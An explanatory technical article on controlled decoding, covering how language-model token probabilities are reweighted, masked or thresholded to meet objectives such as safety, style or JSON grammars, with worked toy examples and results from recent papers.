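# Controlled decoding: steering a language model's choice of tokens to meet a user's stated objective

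## What controlled decoding is

Controlled decoding changes what a language model writes without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model writes one token, or small piece of text, at a time. At each step, a separate program forbids some of the possible next tokens or changes how likely they are, according to a stated objective. The objective might be that a reply gives no help with a crime, or that it stays formal. Much of the literature treats the technique as a form of inference-time alignment, where "inference" means running a model after training.

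### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has a fixed list of them, its vocabulary, with tens of thousands of entries or more. Its input at any moment is the prefix: the user's prompt plus whatever part of the response already exists. From the prefix the model computes one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Then, as Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, set it out, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1:

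p(z) = exp(s(z)) / Σ exp(s(z′))

Here s(z) is the score of token z, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a token that scores 0.51 higher than another is always about 1.67 times as likely.

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prefix and feeds the longer prefix back into the model, which computes new scores. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response. The software never revises a token it has already drawn, so an unlucky early draw affects everything after it.

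Ordinary decoding already restricts which tokens can be sampled. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set total, such as 0.9. Both exclude unlikely tokens because sampling one can derail a sentence. Controlled decoding also intervenes when tokens are chosen, but does so to meet a user's stated objective.

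A toy case helps. Suppose that at some point in a response only four tokens are possible.

| Token | Base probability | Chance of an acceptable response (V) | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.3 |

To draw a token, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.50 gives A, one from 0.50 to 0.80 gives B, one from 0.80 to 0.95 gives C, and anything higher gives D. The third column shows the chance that the finished response is acceptable if the model takes that token and then continues as usual. The draw gives A half the time, and four in five of the responses that follow from A are unacceptable. Averaged over the draw, the chance of an acceptable response is 0.50 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.46. Average helpfulness, calculated the same way,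 is 0.735.

The numbers are invented, and chosen so that helpfulness and acceptability conflict, because control would be easy if they agreed. The token to which the model gives the highest probability is the most helpful one, but also the most likely to lead to an unacceptable response.

### Where control enters, and what access it needs

In controlled decoding, a controller alters the probabilities produced by the base model, whose weights stay fixed. This happens after the softmax, and the next token is then drawn from the altered probabilities. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, stressed that their method needs only the base model's output scores. Rating every token in a vocabulary takes a lot of compute, so they rated only the 200 most likely at each step and found that this worked well.

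Other methods need access to the model's internal computations. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to predict whether a response will end up safe. The scorer uses the base model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers the model computes before it scores possible next tokens. Someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can access these numbers, but someone using a model through a company's interface cannot.

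Even output probabilities are hard to get from many hosted services. In 2021 OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens, and Liu and colleagues used these to steer GPT-3 Ada, a small version of GPT-3. When they sampled 25 continuations of each prompt, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%.

The gap has since narrowed. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its current interface, lists log probabilities as an optional extra, and *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, from its Java library documentation, gives the limit as the top 20 tokens. Many models may not provide log probabilities at all. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though one of them still got some from GPT-5.1. According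 to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off, so its users get no token probabilities if the rule in the error message still holds.

A short list of candidates limits what steering can achieve. Suppose a service showed only the top two tokens of the toy example. A and B would remain, at 0.625 and 0.375 after rescaling, and no amount of steering could raise the chance of an acceptable response above B's 0.6, because the better options were in the tail. Showing twenty tokens from a real vocabulary is less restrictive than showing two out of four, but it causes the same problem, which is worst where the base model most strongly favors the wrong tokens.

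### Reward, value and distance

A controller needs a score for how well a text meets the objective. A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt x and a finished response y and returns such a score, r(x, y). Its training usually starts from pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer. A cost model scores harm in the same way, with higher numbers meaning more harm. Some rewards need no training. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used the logarithm of a response's length in one experiment, because length can be measured exactly. Einbinder and colleagues score a safe response 1 and an unsafe one 0.

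A trained reward model only approximates the objective, often roughly, and its errors affect any decoding method that relies on it. The model that Mudgal and colleagues trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness picked the response that people preferred in 71% of held-out pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

There is also a problem of timing. The reward arrives when the response is complete, and the controller has to act long before that. The value function bridges the gap. It is the expected final reward if the base model writes the rest of the response from a given prefix:

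V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[ r(x, y) | x, y₁…yₜ ]

E is the average over all the ways the base model might finish the response, each weighted by its probability. When the reward is 1 or 0, that average is the probability that the response ends up acceptable, and the V column in the table shows this probability. The value of a prefix also equals the average value of its possible next tokens, so the 0.46 worked out above is the value of the prefix just before the next token is drawn, and control means doing better than that average.

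Nobody can compute V exactly for a real model, because that would mean following every possible continuation. In practice, a trained model called a prefix scorer estimates it. V also assumes that the base model finishes the text alone, so if the controller keeps intervening at later tokens, the true chance of a good ending will differ from V.

The last quantity measures how far control has pulled the model from its habits. Write p for the base model's probabilities and q for the controlled ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is

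KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) · ln( q(z) / p(z) )

with the sum again over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as q puts weight on tokens that p considered unlikely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Mudgal and colleagues treat a large divergence as a warning of two things, that the model is losing its general abilities and that the controller is exploiting flaws in the reward model.

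In the toy example, raising V further requires a larger KL divergence from the original token probabilities. Giving all four tokens an equal chance lifts average V from 0.46 to 0.66, with a divergence of 0.31 nats. Always choosing C raises V to 0.9 and the divergence to 1.90 nats. Always choosing D adds only 0.05 to V but another 1.10 nats of divergence, for a total of 3.00, and expected helpfulness drops to 0.3.

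These divergences are for a single token, and they add up over a response. Mudgal and colleagues compared methods only at divergences below 10 nats for a whole response, because past that point models show clear signs of overfitting to the reward. A controller that added 0.31 nats at every token would exceed that limit after 33 tokens, or roughly two sentences, so it has to either make smaller changes at each token or intervene at fewer tokens.

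### Prompting, fine-tuning and best-of-N

Prompting states the objective in words at the start of the prefix. It needs no special access, but the probabilities depend on how the model responds to those words, and it doesn't check the result against an outside score.

Fine-tuning trains the model's weights further until it produces the wanted behaviour by default. The model then runs at its usual speed, but a new objective or a new base model requires another round of training.

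Best-of-N is the method most similar to controlled decoding. It samples N complete responses from the base model, scores each one with a reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. (Some papers write K for N.) From the prefix in the toy example, four samples would include at least one acceptable response about 92% of the time, against 46% for a single sample. Best-of-N would return an acceptable response that often if the reward model always scored one highest when the samples included one. The divergence from the base model also stays small. A standard upper bound is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 nats for the entire response when N = 4.

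That efficiency makes best-of-N hard to beat. In Mudgal and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness experiment, none of their own decoding methods matched it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also got their best inference-time results from best-of-N, ahead of the token-level methods they tried. Best-of-N needs only finished texts, so it also works on a hosted model whose probabilities are unavailable.

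The main reasons to control individual tokens are to reduce computation and delay. Best-of-N generates N responses and keeps only one, and the user sees nothing until all N are complete. If good responses are rare, N has to be very large. A controller that works token by token can steer the text away from a bad ending before the model writes it.

### How the methods developed

Today's methods build on PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Before each token, PPLM used a small topic or sentiment classifier to adjust the model's hidden activations. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured PPLM at 3.1 seconds a token on the largest GPT-2, against 0.06 for the model alone. GeDi itself needed about 0.1 seconds, because it left the activations alone and adjusted the output probabilities, using a smaller language model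 to rate every candidate token at once. FUDGE (2021) used a classifier trained to predict whether the finished text would have the wanted attribute, whereas earlier classifiers had judged the text so far. DExperts, from the same year, shifted the base model's scores by the difference between the scores of two small models, one tuned on wanted text and the other on unwanted text. Mudgal and colleagues, in work first posted in 2023, gave these methods a common theory by showing that reweighting by V gives the best trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence at each token. Attention has since moved to thresholds. El Hajj Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, maximise one objective while holding the others to minimum levels. Einbinder and colleagues (2026) reject tokens whose estimated value is too low, and Chittepu and colleagues (2026) turn a limit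 on average harm into a penalty that existing decoders can use. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, got the best results in nearly all their tests by steering between 20% and 80% of tokens rather than every token.

### Masking, reweighting and refusing

For all their variety, the methods that work on output probabilities rely on three operations.

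Masking sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. It suits rules that a program can check immediately, such as a ban on a particular word. In the toy example, forbidding A raises the probabilities of B, C and D to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

Reweighting multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with the token's score, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. The steering strength (λ) sets how steeply the factor grows. A becomes rarer and D more common, but no token is ruled out. At strength zero, the base model's probabilities are unchanged.

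Refusing below a threshold means removing every token whose score is below a fixed level c and keeping the relative odds of the others. Krause and colleagues had already used such a filter in addition to their reweighting. Setting c to 0.5 removes A and leaves the other three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the same as under the mask. But the grounds for removing A are much weaker, because its score is a forecast, whereas the mask removes a token that itself breaks a rule. Even if the forecast of 0.2 is perfect, one in five responses beginning with A would have been fine.

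## Turning a user's request into something a decoder can apply

The wording of a user's objective largely determines whether a decoder can forbid a token outright or has to act on a forecast. A program can't test whether text obeys "Don't be rude", but it can check for words on a banned list. However, a polite sentence can contain a banned word, and a rude one can avoid them all. A request usually loses some of its meaning when it is rewritten so that a decoder can apply it.

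### What a program can check, and when

| Objective | Example | When a check is possible | What the decoder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on partial text | Answer with A, B, C or D; write valid JSON | At every token | A token list or a grammar |
| Rule on the finished text | Mention the filing deadline | At the end | Several finished candidates, or a forecast |
| Graded quality | Helpfulness | At the end, with a reward model | The reward model, and usually a prefix scorer |
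| Principle in plain words | "Answer as a poet would" | Never directly | The base model's predictions with and without the principle |
| Several qualities at once | Truthful, kind and helpful | Depends on each quality | Weights or an order of priority |

The usual way to state a rule on partial text is a JSON schema. JSON is a plain-text format for structured data, and a schema lists the fields a document must have and the type of value each may hold. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested six decoding frameworks on 10,000 schemas from real use. In most uses, such frameworks guarantee output that fits the schema, but a schema only covers form. It can require a "dose" field to hold a number but can't ensure that the number is correct. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) finds that the gap between valid form and correct meaning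 varies with model size.

A program can enforce a 100-word limit by counting words as they are generated, but stopping at the limit may cut a sentence in half. A required fact is harder to enforce because it could appear in the last sentence, so a response can't be rejected for omitting it until the response is complete. The decoder can generate several complete responses and check each one, or it can look ahead, as the 2024 search method DeAL does.

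Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, built this difference in timing into their decoder, InferenceGuard. It scores task success only when the response ends, but counts harm earlier. Where a safety model can score unfinished text, each harmful passage uses up part of a fixed budget, and later harmless text can't restore it. Where harm can be measured only at the end, the researchers train a small model to predict it from the base model's hidden states.

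When a request names several qualities, the user has to say how much each one matters relative to the others. In *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), the user gives sensitivity, empathy, being non-judgemental, truthfulness and helpfulness weights that add up to one. Safety isn't weighted, because Banerjee and colleagues argue that a weighted sum can't enforce a strict priority when enough of one quality can always make up for too little of another. They deal with harm first and apply the weights afterwards. The reasoning is sound, but their first step is softer than the "hard constraints" they call for, because it edits the base model's parameters to make harmful text less likely and doesn't set any token's probability to zero.

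### Token lists with hard and soft penalties

The simplest objective to apply is a list of permitted tokens. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, subtract a penalty γ from the probability of every token that is not on the list:

score(z) = p(z) if z is on the list, and p(z) − γ if it is not

The decoder adds up these scores over a set number of steps and picks the token with the highest total. An infinite γ is a hard mask, and a small one only discourages. (The method also divides every score by a temperature, but dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change which is highest.)

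Suppose that in one step of the toy example, B, C and D are on the list and A is not. A has a probability of 0.50, so a penalty of 0.1 leaves it at 0.40, still ahead of B at 0.30. With any penalty above 0.2, the decoder chooses B. In general, a forbidden token is still chosen whenever its lead over the best permitted token is larger than the penalty γ. Since no probability exceeds 1, a penalty of 1 works almost exactly like an infinite one.

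Yao and colleagues tried this on multiple-choice questions, where the permitted tokens are the answer letters. They added small spacing errors to the prompts, such as an extra space after "Answer:", and counted only exact matches as correct. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the errors cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.08% to 34.31% and Gemma 3 1B's from 42.99% to zero. Random guessing among the letters would score above zero, so Gemma had probably stopped answering in letters.

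Llama recovered to 56.09% and Gemma to just over 40% when the token list was combined with a line in the prompt naming the permitted answers. The line had little effect without the token list. On MMLU, a harder test of academic knowledge, the token list alone brought only marginal gains, but using both raised Gemma from zero to 39.02%.

The best penalty, γ, varied by model. Llama 3.2 3B stopped improving at a γ of about 0.6, whereas Gemma's score stayed near zero at low penalties and jumped when γ reached 1. The formula would produce this pattern if Gemma put nearly all its probability on a forbidden token, though Yao and colleagues attribute it more loosely to overconfidence.

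The method requires that the user can list the possible answers in advance, each as a single token. It corrects the form of an answer the model could already give, and helps little when the answer is a paragraph.

### Using the model's own response to a principle

A user who wants replies in the style of a poet can't list the permitted tokens and probably has no reward model for poetry. The user can put the request in the prompt, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding* that models often follow such requests only partly. When told to act as a poet and asked for something that would cause a financial crisis, their model gave a plain answer about a failing bank, whereas their method, OPAD, produced verse.

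OPAD measures how the principle changes the model's predictions, then exaggerates the change. At each token it does the following:

1. Run the base model with the principle in the prompt, which gives each token z a probability p₁(z).
2. Run it again on the same text without the principle, which gives p₀(z).
3. Compute r(z) = ln( p₁(z) / p₀(z) ), which is positive if the principle made the token more likely.
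4. Multiply p₁(z) by exp(λ·r(z)), rescale so the results add up to one, and choose the next token.

When the steering strength (λ) is zero, this is ordinary prompting. Suppose the principle in the toy example is "be careful", and it shifts the base model slightly towards C and D.

| Token | Without principle | With principle | Ratio | OPAD, λ = 1 | OPAD, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
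| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

At λ = 2 the most likely token is D, even though the base model gave it the lowest probability both with and without the principle. D ranks first because adding the principle doubled its probability, and a rare token's probability can double on very little evidence.

The full method also adds the log ratio from the previous step. As written, that term is for a token the decoder has already chosen, so it is the same for every candidate and cancels in the rescaling. It can affect the choice of token only if the software carries over the previous step's ratios for the whole vocabulary, and the results suggest that it does. Against plain prompting on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, the two-step version won 35.8% of comparisons and the one-step version won 30.3%.

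Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, a judge model, compare 400 responses per dataset. On general helpfulness and harmlessness, OPAD won 35.8% of comparisons with prompting and lost 23.5%, and the rest were ties. Against best-of-16 on the same model, it won 25.3% and lost 36.3%. OPAD did much better when the principle was a role to play, such as a poet or a talk show host. On Vicuna-7B, with a different judge, it won 56.0% of the role-play comparisons with prompting and lost 7.5%.

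The lead narrowed to 39.5% against 12.5% with the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna, which is better at following instructions unaided. Current models are better still, so the gain over simply asking is probably smaller today.

On the role-playing data, steering more strongly by raising λ from 0.5 to 2 cut OPAD's win rate from 55.5% to 39.0% and raised its loss rate from 7.3% to 48.8%. Running the model a second time also roughly doubles the time per token, from 0.037 to 0.073 seconds on Vicuna.

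A deeper limitation is that r(z) measures how much the principle changes the model's predictions, not whether the response satisfies the principle. If the principle "be careful" wrongly makes the model refuse, OPAD will amplify the refusal. Zhu and colleagues themselves warn that OPAD can produce formulaic, rigid outputs.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio, dividing a token's probability after the model is trained on people's preferences by its probability before. To avoid choosing an unlikely token just because its ratio is high, the method first drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In the table above, a cutoff of 0.3 would remove D, since its probability of 0.10 is only a quarter of A's 0.40. But the preference is fixed during training, so a user can't state a new one in the prompt.

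### What a user supplies for a personal preference

Amulet and PAD both take a preference in words, and differ in what has to exist beforehand.

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) requires no training. The user supplies a question and a short preference prompt, such as a request for a creative or concise answer. Amulet starts from the same two sets of predictions as OPAD, but repeatedly amplifies the difference between them before choosing each token, with a penalty for moving too far from the prompted model. It received the highest average score from a reward model in 75% of 64 combinations of model, dataset and preference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average creativity score was 0.33 with no stated preference, 0.34 with prompting and 0.56 with Amulet.

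Amulet did less well on verbosity, scoring highest in only half the combinations. Most runs peaked at 40 to 80 rounds of amplification per token and then got worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect overfitting to a signal that only approximates what the user wants.

*PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires no more from the user, but a developer must first train a reward model that takes the preference as an input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained one from Llama 3 8B and used it to score the ten most likely tokens at each step. GPT-4 rated PAD's responses better than the base model's 84% of the time on average across helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, compared with 78% for prompting alone. The same reward model also worked with other base models and with preferences it had not been trained on, such as "expert" and "creative". Generation took two to three times as long and needed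 about 17 gigabytes of extra memory.

A user with an unusual preference and an open-weight model can use Amulet or OPAD immediately. PAD makes more sense for a service that can spread the cost of one reward model over many users.

### Every response, the average response, or a share of responses

A score and a threshold (c) still don't settle what the user is asking for. "Safety of at least 0.7" could mean that every response must reach 0.7, that the average must, or that some stated share of responses must. Write s for a response's score and α for the fraction of failures the user will tolerate. Here are ten responses:

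0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.85, 0.80, 0.40, 0.30

| Requirement | In symbols | Result with c = 0.7 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every response | s ≥ c for all responses | Fails: two are below 0.7 |
| Average | E[s] ≥ c | Passes: the average is 0.78 |
| Share | P(s ≥ c) ≥ 1 − α | Fails: 80% reach 0.7, and the user asked for 90% |

If the 0.40 were raised to 0.70, the responses would pass the share test but still fail the strictest test because of the 0.30. Responses can also pass the share test and fail the average test, as would nine responses at 0.70 and one at zero, which average 0.63.

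Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for when very safe responses offset unsafe ones in an average. In their cost model, any response with a cost above zero is unsafe. Two responses with costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so the pair passes even though one response is unsafe. They also took a model that met the limit on average cost while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further fine-tuning against that limit made it no safer, but penalising each unsafe response separately did.

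*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit on average harm still allows serious failures. If 10% of responses have a harm score of 0.95 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.095, which meets a limit of 0.1. When harm scores can't be negative, that limit does restrict how common serious failures are, since at most one response in nine can score 0.9 or higher. Costs like Peng and colleagues' can be negative, so this restriction doesn't hold for them.

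Limits on averages remain common because they are easier to work with. Chittepu and colleagues call their limit on average harm a soft constraint.

A target share of acceptable responses must also specify which responses it covers. If 90% of responses across all prompts must be acceptable, one prompt in ten could fail every time. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, therefore limits the failure rate for each prompt and counts only the responses that users see. The system samples several responses to the prompt and checks them. If it can't establish that failures are rare enough, it returns nothing, so greater reliability leaves some prompts unanswered.

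When a model does the scoring, the hardest kind of requirement to meet is one that applies to every response. InferenceGuard tries to meet such a requirement for safety, and Ji and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their decoder would produce safe responses with a probability approaching one. In their tests, 100% of responses were safe with Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, but only 91.04% were safe with Alpaca-7B.

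### Rewriting one vague request

Take the request "be helpful but keep it safe and short". One usable translation is:

- **Primary objective:** make the average score from a helpfulness reward model as high as possible.
- **Minimum level:** at least 99% of responses must score 0.9 or more for safety.
- **Checkable rule:** every response must be at most 120 words long.

Each part of the request gets a different kind of requirement. Helpfulness only needs to be high on average, because one dull answer among many good ones does little damage. An average doesn't work for safety, because a harmless answer doesn't make up for a dangerous one. No safety model is reliable enough to guarantee that every response is safe, so the user can instead require that a high share of them be safe. A program can count words exactly, so the user can require every response to meet a word limit. SITAlign, the method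 in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, makes a similar split.

The user never chose these numbers. "Short" meant short for the question, and 120 words is far too many for naming the capital of France and perhaps too few for explaining how two medicines interact. "Safe" is now defined by what the safety model learned from its training examples, and it may have learned to score refusals highly. "Helpful" is now a prediction of what the people who labelled the training data would prefer, and this user's preferences may differ from theirs.

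The parts of the translated request can also conflict in ways that the user's original sentence left to common sense. A decoder close to its length limit may not have room for both the rest of the instructions and a warning about a drug overdose. A person would write a longer answer, but the translated request doesn't allow one.

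## Masking tokens that would break a rule

Rules that a program can check at every token, such as a JSON schema, are the easiest part of a request to enforce, because a mask keeps any finished response from breaking them. But the response may be worse than the one the base model would have written without the mask, and researchers disagree about how often that happens and why.

### Building the mask

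The rule usually takes the form of a grammar, a finite set of patterns that together define which strings are valid. A grammar for dates, for example, might require four digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and two more digits. Grammar-constrained decoding repeats four steps for every token:

1. Work out which tokens could still lead to a valid string, given the text so far.
2. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
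3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to one.
4. Draw a token from these probabilities and add it to the text.

Only the first step is difficult. For a simple pattern like the date, the software can use a finite-state automaton, which is a set of states with an arrow for each character that may come next. After "2026-", the automaton is in the state just before the month, and every arrow out of that state is labeled with a digit. JSON needs more because objects can sit inside other objects and every closing bracket has to match an opening one. The software therefore also keeps a stack, a running list of the brackets still open.

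A token often covers several characters and may straddle two parts of the grammar. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) give the example of the token "({" in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, where the parenthesis ends one part of a program and the brace begins the next. Their decoder removes such a token from the text and requires its replacement to begin with the part that fitted. It also saves time by drawing a token before checking it, and draws another only if the check fails. The decoder ran more than three times as fast as two methods that list the valid tokens in advance, because a good model's first choice is usually valid.

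Speed also depends on how the grammar is written. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars defining the same strings always produce the same mask, but the computation needed to produce it can differ. One of their grammars builds a string by putting a letter in front of a shorter string, and the work per token stays constant. Another builds the same strings by joining any two shorter ones, and if the parser tracks every possible split, the work per token grows with the square of the text's length.

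### What the mask guarantees, and when it fails

The mask permits the token that ends a response only once the text is a complete valid string. Alpay and Senturk prove from this that every response ending in that token is valid. The guarantee doesn't cover responses that stop for any other reason. For example, if the software reaches its token limit just after `{"dose": 5`, the mask has permitted every token, but the text isn't valid JSON because the closing brace is missing.

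Endless repetition leads to the same failure. A rule that asks for a whole number allows another digit after every digit, so a model that starts repeating zeros can continue until it hits the limit. Li and colleagues require the number to end with a symbol that fits the context, such as a closing parenthesis. The model can then end the number but doesn't have to, unless the rule also caps the number of digits.

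A sensible length limit is harder to set for free text inside a format. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested a JSON format with two text fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer to a school maths problem. The small model Qwen3.5-2B produced JSON that a program could read only 88.4% of the time with the mask, compared with 82.2% without it. The likely cause of the remaining failures is the 600-token limit on reasoning, which a long response can use up before the model closes the first field. Software that receives masked output should therefore check that the response was not cut off.

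### How masking distorts the model's choices

A mask checks whether a token can still lead to a valid string, but not how likely the model is to write one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five-bit strings. The rule accepts 00000 and any string that starts with 1, making 17 of the 32 possible strings valid. The base model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at every position, so all 32 strings are equally likely.

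| String | Base model | With a mask | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| Each of the 16 strings starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| Each of the other 15 strings | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

"Correct" here means that the invalid strings are removed and the valid ones keep their relative odds. At the first position, the mask permits both 0 and 1, so each has a probability of 1/2. After a 0, the mask forbids 1 at all four remaining positions, so the decoder must write 00000. Half of all responses are therefore 00000, more than eight times the correct share.

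The same thing happens in real code. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model completing a function that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model gave 57.4% of its probability to `matrix_rank`, an old name that PyTorch 2.0 no longer accepts, 19.2% to the current name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to the unrelated function `matrix_power`.

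A mask can't reject "matrix" at the start, because `matrix_power` also begins with it. Once the text reaches `matrix_`, the mask blocks "rank", which had 99.6% of the probability, and "power" gets most of the remaining probability. The masked model wrote `matrix_power` 57.7% of the time and the right name 20.1% of the time, although the base model had assigned the right name about 96 times the probability of `matrix_power`.

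### The exact correction

The remedy follows from the value function V. With a reward of 1 for a valid response and 0 for any other, V(x) is the chance that the base model finishes validly from prefix x without a mask. The chance that it draws token z next and then finishes validly is p(z | x) · V(xz), where xz is the prefix with z added. Dividing by V(x), the chance of finishing validly at all, gives the probability of z among valid responses only:

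q(z | x) = p(z | x) · V(xz) / V(x)

These probabilities add up to one because V(x) is the average of V(xz) over the possible next tokens. The formula is also exact. If we multiply it along a whole response, each V in a numerator cancels with the same V in the next denominator, which leaves the base model's probability for the string divided by V at the start. Every valid string is scaled up by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change.

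For the five-bit strings, V is 17/32 at the start, 1 after a first 1, and 1/16 after a first 0, because the base model would then have to choose 0 four more times. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17.

In the toy example, suppose that "acceptable" means "valid". All four tokens can still lead to a valid response, so a mask changes nothing.

| Token | Base model, and with a mask | Chance of finishing validly (V) | Exact correction |
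|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Masking produces A more than twice as often as it should. In effect, it treats V as 1 for every permitted token, so the distortion is worst when permitted tokens differ widely in V. If a model nearly always writes valid JSON, V is close to 1 at every token it is likely to choose, so masking hardly distorts its output. The exact correction requires V, which nobody can compute for a real model and grammar.

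### Sampling again, going back, or estimating V

Rejection sampling avoids the problem. The model writes without a mask, and the software discards invalid responses until a valid one appears, so valid responses come out in exactly the right proportions. The average number of attempts is one divided by V at the start, or about two for the five-bit strings. Real grammars can require many more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test scripts for the database SQLite, and only 2 of 500 samples satisfied their grammar, or about one valid script per 250 attempts.

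ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), introduced by Park and colleagues in 2024, estimates V from earlier samples. It starts with V = 1 for every permitted token, which is ordinary masking. After each sample, it lowers the estimates for prefixes that were found to lead to dead ends. For the five-bit strings, a single sample of 00000 lowers the estimate for a first 0 from 1 to its exact value, 1/16. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that with larger grammars, the estimates can take thousands of samples to start converging. After 100 SQLite scripts, ASAp's output was further from the correct distribution than that of ordinary masking.

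AdapTrack uses similar estimates but applies them to the response in progress, by going back and changing earlier tokens. Suppose its first draw in the five-bit example is 0. The decoder finds that 1 can't come next, so it halves its estimate of V after a first 0. With the new estimate, the probability of starting with 0 should have been 1/3 instead of 1/2. To make up the difference, the decoder keeps the 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise switches to 1. At the next three positions it keeps the 0 with probabilities 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17. The chance of ending with 00000 is

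1/2 × 2/3 × 3/5 × 5/9 × 9/17 = 1/17

Here the first sample is already exact. In general, the proof covers only strings the decoder has explored, because the decoder still assumes V = 1 for unexplored branches.

Li and colleagues tested AdapTrack on 419 functions of the TensorFlow library that have a longer name in version 2. The models tended to write the old name. When the rule permitted only version 2 names, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B wrote the correct name 6.0% of the time without a mask, 11.0% with a mask and 50.6% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 files of real code from GitHub, the gain over masking was smaller, from 31.1% to 41.9%. AdapTrack called the language model about 20% more often than masking did when the old names were valid, and 60% more often when they weren't.

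Approximately Aligned Decoding, which Melcer and colleagues proposed in 2024, also backtracks after an error. It uses a rule from speculative decoding, a technique for making language models run faster, to determine how much text to keep. This reduces resampling but leaves some distortion.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start from a complete masked response and revise it repeatedly, using a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). At each step the software cuts the response at a random point and has the model write a new ending under the mask. It then accepts the new version w′ in place of the old version w with probability

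min( 1, p(w′) · g(w | w′) / ( p(w) · g(w′ | w) ) )

Here p is the base model's probability for the whole string, and g(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current version is w. The formula doesn't require any value of V, because V at the start would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

In the simplest variant, the software proposes a rewrite of the whole response at each step. If the current five-bit string is 00000, it always accepts a proposed string that starts with 1. If the current string starts with 1, it accepts a proposed 00000 only one time in 16, because the mask proposes 00000 16 times too often. The share of 00000 falls from 1/2 to about 0.069 after five steps and 0.059 after ten, which is 1/17 to three decimal places.

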